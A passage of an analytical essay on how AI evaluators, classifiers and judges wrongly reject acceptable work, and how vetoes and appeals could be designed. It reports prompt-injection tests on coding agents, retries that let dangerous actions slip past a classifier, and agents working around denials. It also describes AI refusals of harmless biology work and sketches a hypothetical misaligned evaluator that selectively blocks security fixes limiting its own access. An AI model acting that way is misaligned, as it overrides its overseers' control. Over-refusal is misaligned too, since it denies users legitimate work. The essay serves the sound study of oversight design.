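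OpenAI's Auto-review denied 7 of the 720 actions it reviewed in the snapshot described earlier, so it wrongly rejected at most about 1% of them. Anthropic also commissioned a test in which web pages and files contained hidden malicious instructions. With Auto-review on, 5.8% of the attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, compared with 19% when the agent had full access. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The published results count only successful attacks, so an evaluator that blocked every action would have scored perfectly.

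### When the answer key is wrong

Most automatic evaluators of scientific and mathematical work compare an answer with a reference solution. If the reference is wrong, even an evaluator that compares them perfectly will reject a correct answer, much as Content ID makes wrongful claims when an ownership record is wrong.

This happened in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well AI agents solve theoretical physics problems. Experts contributed 50 problems with unpublished answers, choosing ones whose answers were easy to check but hard to guess. Each problem would typically take a leading specialist about a day or less. At first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to have got several problems wrong. When the researchers went back to the experts who had written those problems, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' own solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected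 solution in each case, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

Before the correction, then, most of Astra's rejected answers were right. The paper doesn't specify how many "several" is, but an example shows why this would happen to the strongest agent first. Suppose that 10% of the original solutions were wrong, with the errors spread evenly across the problems each agent solved. The number of correct answers below is each agent's final score with web access.

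| Agent | Correct answers | Rightly rejected | Wrongly rejected | Share of rejections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 1 | 4.9 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 4 | 4.6 | 53% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 16 | 3.4 | 18% |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 29 | 2.1 | 7% |

The false rejection rate is 10% for every agent, but precision falls sharply as the agents improve because fewer of their answers deserve rejection. An answer key that is good enough for a weak agent can therefore be nearly useless for finding a strong agent's mistakes.

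The researchers found the errors by rechecking answers that the key had rejected. If they had trusted the key, Astra's score would have been lower and the errors would have stayed in the test. The key is much less likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one, since an agent would have to arrive at exactly the same wrong number as the expert.

Chandra and colleagues had already tried to prevent another kind of false rejection, in which a simple comparison treats two equivalent forms of a formula as different. An AI judge could translate one form into another, but the researchers thought it would add errors of its own, so they supplied values for the quantities in each formula and required every agent to produce numbers. A later check still found two problems that didn't fully specify which conventions to use, and the researchers changed the answer key to accept the alternatives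 the agents had chosen. The one problem Astra failed also depends partly on wordplay in the question, and no other agent solved it.

Medical tests have similar problems to those in physics. Okonkwo and colleagues cite an audit of MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, that corrected more than twenty errors in the test's calculators. Okonkwo and colleagues marked their own short-answer image questions by checking whether the model's answer matched or contained the wording of the key. Such a rule would mark "enlarged heart" wrong if the key said "cardiomegaly". Fable 5 had the best score on one of these sets with only 46%, and some of the answers marked wrong may have been correct but worded differently.

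### What a faulty verifier does to training

Developers also use this kind of marking to train models. In reinforcement learning with a verifier, a model attempts many problems, software checks each final answer, and training makes the accepted answers more likely. A false rejection then changes both the model's score and what it learns.

Suppose the verifier rejects a correct answer with probability *f* and accepts a wrong one with probability *m*, and that an accepted answer earns a reward of 1. A correct answer earns 1 − *f* on average and a wrong one earns *m*, so the advantage of being correct is

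$$(1-f) - m$$

With *f* at 20% and no misses, the advantage falls from 1 to 0.8. The model still learns in the right direction, but more slowly.

The loss is greatest on problems the model can only just solve. Many training methods generate several attempts at the same problem and compare their rewards, so the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt gets the same reward. If the verifier rejects each correct attempt with probability *f*, the chance that it rejects all *k* correct attempts is *f* to the power *k*. With *f* at 20%, this chance is 20% for a problem with one correct attempt, but only 0.16% for a problem with four.

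This calculation assumes the errors are independent, but real errors often repeat. A verifier that doesn't treat 1/2 and 0.5 as equal will reject every answer written in the wrong form, and the model will learn to use the other form, which does little harm. But if the reference solution is wrong, the verifier rejects the correct answer every time and rewards the model whenever it makes the same mistake.

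### AI judges that decline to judge

When there is no answer key, researchers often use another AI model as a judge. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener and colleagues used three judges, from companies whose models they weren't testing, to decide whether each response was a refusal. All three disagreed with one another on only 2% of the responses, nearly always about the kind of refusal. On a sample of 150 responses, the judges' verdicts matched a simple search for refusal phrases 97% of the time. But recognizing a refusal is easy, and judges that agree can still make the same mistakes.

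An AI evaluator can also refuse to give a verdict. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of screening for dangerous genetic designs, asked several models to classify 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to classify 57 of the toxin stand-ins and 37 of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 stand-ins and 18 harmless sequences, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. The study's error rates exclude these refusals. If a system using Sonnet 5 treated refusals as rejections, it would block at least 37% of the harmless sequences. If it let them through, 57% of the toxin stand-ins would pass unexamined.

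### What users do after a false block

Rewording a request sometimes helps. Removing the claim of authorisation helped with the security students' prompts, but a plainer prompt reversed only 9% of Fable 5's refusals in the rare disease cases. Users may not know what to reword. According to Anthropic, the classifiers on Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 also check files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

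Switching to another model is often easier, and Anthropic's apps do it automatically, though the answer then comes from a weaker model. Professionals can also use Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives them access to some Claude models with looser biology safeguards. Organisations that test AI models can't switch, because they need results for a particular model. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several such organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to another model.

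The best figures on users who turn off a check concern Claude Code's permission prompts, which mostly interrupt people over safe commands. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts entirely or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. These groups may overlap with the 43% of active command-line users who had written rules letting the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers nearly the same as allowing everything. These people were reacting to repeated questions rather than to an AI evaluator's rejections, and Anthropic published the figures to promote auto mode as the alternative. Still, the figures show how readily users remove a whole check to avoid its false alarms.

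Auto mode seems to interrupt less. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that about 10% of session transcripts at Gusto, a payroll software company, included a denial, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate work. The figure doesn't distinguish correct denials from false ones. At Anthropic's false-positive rate of 0.4%, false denials alone would affect 10% of sessions if the classifier checked about 26 harmless actions in each.

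Auto mode never approves some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. Users who think the classifier is wrong about one of these must run the command themselves or leave auto mode. Leaving removes the classifier's protection from everything else the agent does while they are out of it. Repeated blocks can have the same effect, because Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission after three in a row. Anthropic's paid testers approved most dangerous commands when they answered such prompts. A user who has just seen three blocks may be more alert than those testers were, but a run of false rejections could still replace the classifier with a much weaker check.

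## Which lessons from content moderation carry over to AI vetoes?

Content moderation suggests that an AI veto will reject more acceptable work than its operator notices, especially if the evaluator was originally built to alert reviewers. The comparison is limited because an AI agent can often try again within seconds, and companies that sell AI agents lose customers if their evaluators reject too much.

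The five predictions below are inferences from the moderation record, not established findings about AI vetoes.

### Turning flags into rejections multiplies false rejections

An oversensitive system is tolerable if it only flags items, because a reviewer discards its mistakes. When no reviewer checks the flags, as with many of YouTube's decisions in 2020, every flag on acceptable work becomes a false rejection.

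Claude Code's auto mode has a similar structure, except that its reviewer is also software. The first stage flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage clears most of them, which leaves 0.4% of harmless actions blocked. If the first stage could reject actions alone, auto mode would make about 21 times as many false rejections. Anthropic gives both stages the same information, but the first must answer yes or no immediately, while the second reasons before it answers.

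OpenAI's code reviewer, which only comments on proposed changes, is a rougher illustration. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reviewer comments on 36% of the changes that OpenAI's agent Codex writes by itself, and that 46% of those comments lead to a change in the code. If the reviewer rejected every change it now comments on, it would wrongly reject about 19% of the changes Codex writes by itself, assuming one comment per rejected change and that every comment without effect was a false alarm. The real figure would probably be lower, because authors also ignore correct comments about trivial problems.

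The prediction would be wrong if an operator removed the reviewer, left the evaluator's settings unchanged, and found in a random audit that false rejections had barely risen.

### Recorded reversals undercount false rejections

On platforms, fear and hopelessness keep people from appealing. An AI agent has no account to lose, but it can leave an error unrecorded by working around the denial. Trębacz and colleagues report that with Auto-review, Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of denials. If the denial was a mistake, the task still gets done, perhaps less well, and nobody has a reason to report the mistake. OpenAI also tracks how often users override the reviewer, but this measure misses mistakes that users don't notice.

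People may not appeal even when the stakes are high. InsuranceNewsNet's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* quotes Josh Becker, a California legislator, as saying that American health insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and that customers appealed fewer than 0.2% of them. Many of those denials may have been correct, but even if every appeal had succeeded, appeals would have reversed fewer than one in 500.

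Software could partly solve this problem by automatically appealing every rejection, which no platform could expect its users to do. The count of reversals would then miss only the errors that the appeal judge repeated. The prediction that reversals undercount errors would be wrong if a random audit of rejections, including those that agents had worked around, found about as many errors as the operator had already reversed.

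### False rejections concentrate in unusual but acceptable work

An evaluator is more likely to misjudge work that differs from its training examples or looks like a violation. The questions about rare diseases that Claude Fable 5 refused fit this pattern. But Fable 5 also blocked high-school biology, a common subject, so resemblance to dangerous work may matter more than rarity.

Auto mode's default rules could have the same effect. They treat anything the agent decides for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and they treat only the agent's current code repository as trusted. If a company routinely copies files between two of its own servers, auto mode may wrongly reject those transfers until someone adds both servers to the trusted list.

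Errors can also cluster around particular rules. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes an AI judge that used a checklist to decide whether answers contained certain elements. Five of the checklist's 130 question-specific lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors. This is only indirect support, because the judge wrongly rejected just 0.1% of the elements that were present, so the clusters may consist mostly of wrong acceptances.

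To refute the prediction, an audit would have to find similar false rejection rates for common and unusual work.

### Operators who answer only for misses set the threshold too low

An operator who is harmed by misses but not by false rejections will reject too much. The evidence on AI evaluators is mixed. Anthropic's deliberately broad biology classifier for Fable 5 fits the prediction, because its false rejections mostly hurt users, though the danger may be great enough to justify making it that broad.

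Makers of coding tools, by contrast, have accepted more missed problems in return for fewer false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI knowingly made this trade in its code reviewer because people bypass a noisy check. Anthropic likewise accepted more misses in auto mode when it added the second stage. Both companies sell these agents and use them internally, so false rejections lose them customers and waste their own engineers' time.

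The prediction therefore seems to hold only for operators who can ignore the harm from false rejections. A good test would give the same evaluator to two teams, one responsible only for security incidents and the other also responsible for finishing the work. If both chose the same rejection threshold, the incentive would matter less than it appears to in content moderation.

### Accurate matching doesn't help when the standard is wrong

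Content ID's claim on NASA's own footage was an error of this kind, and so were the rejections of GPT-6 Astra's correct physics answers.

*VerifierBench* (2026) tested how well AI models write programs that check other agents' work. GPT-6 Astra's programs wrongly rejected 545 of 1,566 acceptable cases (35%), passed 1,012 and gave no valid verdict on nine. False rejection rates for the other eight models' programs ranged from 21% to 43%. A program applies the same rule every time, so if the rule is wrong, it will repeat the same wrong rejection. Some of the 545 rejections came from other faults, such as misreading the input, rather than from a wrong rule.

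*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised scoring models and found that both tended to make the same errors. One possible cause is that the human raters followed unwritten conventions, which even a more capable judge couldn't reliably apply without being given them.

This prediction would be wrong if a more accurate evaluator stopped making these errors while working from the same faulty rule or record. A capable evaluator might sometimes avoid them by noticing that a rule makes no sense in context, which a fingerprint matcher cannot do.

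### How much do retries help?

Suppose an evaluator rejects 5% of good work and an agent may submit each piece three times. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three attempts fail is

$$0.05^3 = 0.000125$$

so only about 0.01% of good work stays blocked. If the error is systematic, the evaluator rejects the same work every time and the figure remains 5%.

Most evaluators probably fall between these extremes. Suppose 1% of good work always fails and the other 99% has about a 4% chance of failing each attempt, so that about 5% of good work again fails on the first attempt. After three attempts, about 1% of good work is still blocked, and nearly all of it is the work that always fails.

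*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found such a mixture when it repeatedly asked two AI judges to choose between the same pairs of answers. About 14% of verdicts changed on average, but many questions got the same verdict every time, while others got a nearly even split. Consistency doesn't show that a judge is right. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that a judge can repeat its verdicts almost perfectly and still be severely biased by the order of the answers.

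An agent usually changes its work before trying again, which can get around a systematic error. But the agent may also learn to please the checker without doing the task any better, much as YouTubers re-edit lawful videos until a claim disappears. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that returns rejections with reasons and allows three revisions, and warns that such a loop can "converge on the grader rather than on the task". *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) makes the related point that a checker that is reliable on single items can let through more and more bad ones when the generator adapts to its feedback.

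Retries also give bad work more chances. At auto mode's 17% miss rate on real dangerous actions, an agent that tried three times would get through 43% of the time if the misses were independent:

$$1-(1-0.17)^3 \approx 0.43$$

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied programs that AI models rewrote until they passed a set of tests. Allowing more attempts could not remove the risk that a wrong program would pass. The best number of attempts was often below ten, because with more attempts, the harm from wrong programs outweighed the gain from extra correct ones.

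The same problem can arise in training. Trębacz and colleagues warn that training a model too heavily to satisfy an automated check may make its work overcautious or stylised. A false rejection can then affect the model's work on later tasks that the evaluator never checks.

### Small error rates add up over long tasks

If an evaluator wrongly rejects 1% of acceptable steps, and the errors are independent, the chance that a 50-step task meets at least one false rejection is

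$$1-0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$$

| False rejection rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 4% | 18% | 55% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | Nearly 100% |

How much harm a false rejection does depends on whether the agent can continue afterward. Anthropic acknowledges that even a 0.4% rate would be a serious problem for long tasks if every false rejection ended the session, which is why auto mode lets the agent continue. At a 1% rate, with independent errors and three attempts at each step, about one 50-step task in 20,000 would get stuck.

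The result is different when errors are clustered. Suppose the evaluator wrongly rejects half the steps in 2% of tasks and none in the rest. The average is still 1% per step, but only 2% of tasks are affected. Those tasks may be impossible to finish, because the evaluator keeps rejecting the same steps. An operator can't tell from the average rate per step whether errors are clustered.

### The people behind the rejected work

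A model earns nothing from its output and has no legal right to free speech, so a rejection doesn't harm it the way a wrongful removal harms a YouTuber. But the person who asked for the work can still lose an answer about a patient's symptoms or an overnight security fix.

AI evaluators have one advantage over older filters, which is that they can read the context. For instance, an evaluator can see from the user's messages that they asked for a particular deletion. When Anthropic tested a version of auto mode that saw only the agent's actions, it missed fewer dangerous actions but also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

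Anthropic still deliberately withholds some context from the classifier. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the results of the agent's earlier actions, which might contain malicious instructions. Without this context, it can't check whether an agent found a job number in a list or invented it. More context would prevent some false rejections but also make the evaluator easier to mislead.

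Evaluators can also give reasons. The agent can use a reason to see what to change, and an auditor may be able to use it to find a faulty rule, though the stated reason may not be what caused the rejection.

### Arguments for reject-only authority

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, argue for an evaluator that rejects an action if any plausible theory of the world makes it too dangerous. They compare it to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A majority vote could overrule that member, but acting on the most worried member's estimate guarantees that nobody underestimates the danger. In simplified form, the evaluator rejects action *a* if

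$$\max_{\tau} P(\text{harm} \mid \tau, a) > C$$

where *τ* ranges over the plausible theories and *C* is the highest acceptable risk. Small risks add up in the same way as small rates of false rejection. Bengio and colleagues calculate that if each action has a 10% chance of causing disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 25 actions is about 93%.

A veto also prevents good scores on one measure from hiding a serious problem on another. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) gives an example from a software vendor's documentation, in which a filter quarantines a message if a weighted sum of three risks reaches 0.6. A message that is 85% likely to be an attempt to obtain someone's password scores 0.38 if the other risks are zero, so it gets through. If each risk had its own veto, low scores on the other risks could not offset the high one.

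Hamilton argued that a veto is useful even if its holder is no wiser than the legislators, because legislators sometimes make mistakes and the veto has someone in a different position look at the bill again. This supports giving a veto even to a mediocre evaluator, but only if it makes different mistakes from the agent it judges, which may not be true of two AI systems with similar training.

### Arguments against it

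Bengio and colleagues' own experiment shows how a cautious veto can block too much. In 10,000 simulated games, an agent chose up to 25 times among ten options with uncertain rewards, and a reward above a certain limit caused an explosion that ended the game. When the evaluator gave weight to even far-fetched theories, it rejected almost every option. There were few explosions, but the agent earned little. Bengio and colleagues list limiting this overcaution as an open problem.

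*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a similar evaluator and suggests that it also reject questions with extremely improbable premises, because its estimates for them would be unreliable. This precaution is reasonable, but it would make the evaluator tend to reject unusual work.

No technical improvement can completely remove the trade-off between missed dangers and false rejections. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no program can block every dangerous program and only dangerous ones, because doing so would solve a problem that no program can solve in general. An evaluator that never misses a dangerous program must therefore reject some safe ones. The proof gives no minimum error rate, so it doesn't rule out an evaluator whose errors are very rare in practice.

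In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue that refusing to act is not always safe. If an AI system is driving a car towards an obstacle, blocking its next steering command may cause a crash. They trained evaluators that replace a dangerous action with a safer one, and in simulated driving and online shopping these protected the agent better than evaluators that only blocked actions. However, an evaluator that chooses the replacement has far more power than one that can only veto, and a mistaken replacement could itself cause harm.

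California's Senate Bill 1120, which became law in September 2024, lets insurers use AI tools to help review requests for medical care, but only a doctor or other qualified clinician may deny care as medically unnecessary. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120* (2024) quotes the bill's author as warning that wrongful denials can cause serious illness or death, and adds that the approval process may discourage patients from seeking care at all. Insurers opposed the requirement that a clinician have the final say.

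The case for reject-only authority is therefore weak wherever the rejection itself can hurt someone.

### What if the evaluator is misaligned?

A misaligned evaluator pursues aims its operators didn't intend. If it has only a veto, it can't approve a harmful action by itself, which is a substantial protection as long as the other approvers do their jobs. But it can still obstruct useful work, and do so selectively. What follows is reasoning about what such an evaluator could do, not a description of observed behaviour.

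Suppose an evaluator judges 10,000 acceptable items a month and normally rejects 100 of them, or 1%. Fifty of the items are security fixes that would limit the evaluator's access. It could reject all 50 fixes and only 50 of the other 9,950 items. Its overall false rejection rate would still be 1%, so an operator who watched only that rate would not notice the change.

An evaluator with a veto can also steer decisions. If an agent proposes three acceptable designs one after another and the evaluator rejects the first two, the evaluator has in effect chosen the third. Its reasons for rejecting a design could have even more influence, because agents revise their work to address them. The other approvers would see only the final proposal and might not know that better ones had existed.

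The closest parallel in moderation to a misaligned AI evaluator is the copyright claimant who profits from a wrong claim and then judges the uploader's dispute. But claimants want money, so their behaviour is fairly predictable, and YouTube can withdraw their access to Content ID. A misaligned evaluator's aims might be unknown, and it could interfere with any work it reviews.

Hamilton favoured a veto that two-thirds of each house of the legislature could override, partly because he thought so many people were unlikely to have bad motives at once. Letting someone override an AI evaluator would similarly limit the damage it could do. He also expected a president to use such a veto more readily than an absolute one, and an evaluator's designers might likewise set it to reject more if they knew that someone could correct it.

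### How to design a veto

Operators should regularly re-judge a random sample of rejections, including those the agent worked around. Mixing in some accepted items and hiding the original verdicts would help keep auditors from deferring to the evaluator. Auditors should also be able to question the rule itself, or they will repeat any error in it.

An appeal should go to a different judge, but a different AI model may not be different enough. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, which together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Suppose two judges each wrongly reject 5% of good work and their errors have that correlation. The share that both reject is

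$$0.05^2 + 0.21 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 \approx 1.2\%$$

If the errors were independent, the error rate after appeal would be 0.25%. The appeal still corrects about three-quarters of the mistakes, but it leaves five times as many as an independent judge would.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer make more similar errors, which is a reason to use another company's model for appeals. It also found that more accurate models make more similar errors, so this benefit may shrink as models improve. Adding many judges is a poor substitute for finding one that makes different errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the best single judge did better than a panel of nine. Appeals about important work may need to go to a person.

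A successful appeal should cancel the rejection without approving the work, which would then go through the remaining checks. Otherwise the appeal judge would have the power to approve work, which the designers withheld from the evaluator.

Operators should also measure false rejections separately for each rule and type of work, because an average can hide selective or clustered failures. The outside stress test of auto mode, which according to BestHub turned four routine jobs into 128 scenarios, is a useful model. Operators could build similar scenarios from their own common and uncommon tasks.

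False rejections need an explicit cost, even if it is only an estimate. Trębacz and colleagues include one in their rule for when a code reviewer should comment. If *p* is the probability that the comment is correct, *S* the harm it would prevent, *V* the cost of checking it and *F* the cost of a false alarm, the comment is worth making when

$$pS - V - (1-p)F > 0$$

With *S* at 10, *V* at 1 and *F* at 2, the reviewer should comment if it is more than 25% sure. If the operator ignores false alarms by setting *F* to zero, the threshold falls to 10%. For a veto, *F* should include the value of the lost or delayed work, so it may be tiny for a command that the agent can rewrite and large for a medical answer or an urgent repair.

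An evaluator should flag work instead of rejecting it when waiting for a reviewer would do little harm. A proposed code change can usually wait an hour with a comment attached, and someone can still stop it before it takes effect. The evaluator should block a command that would delete a database in the next second, because a reviewer would see the flag too late.
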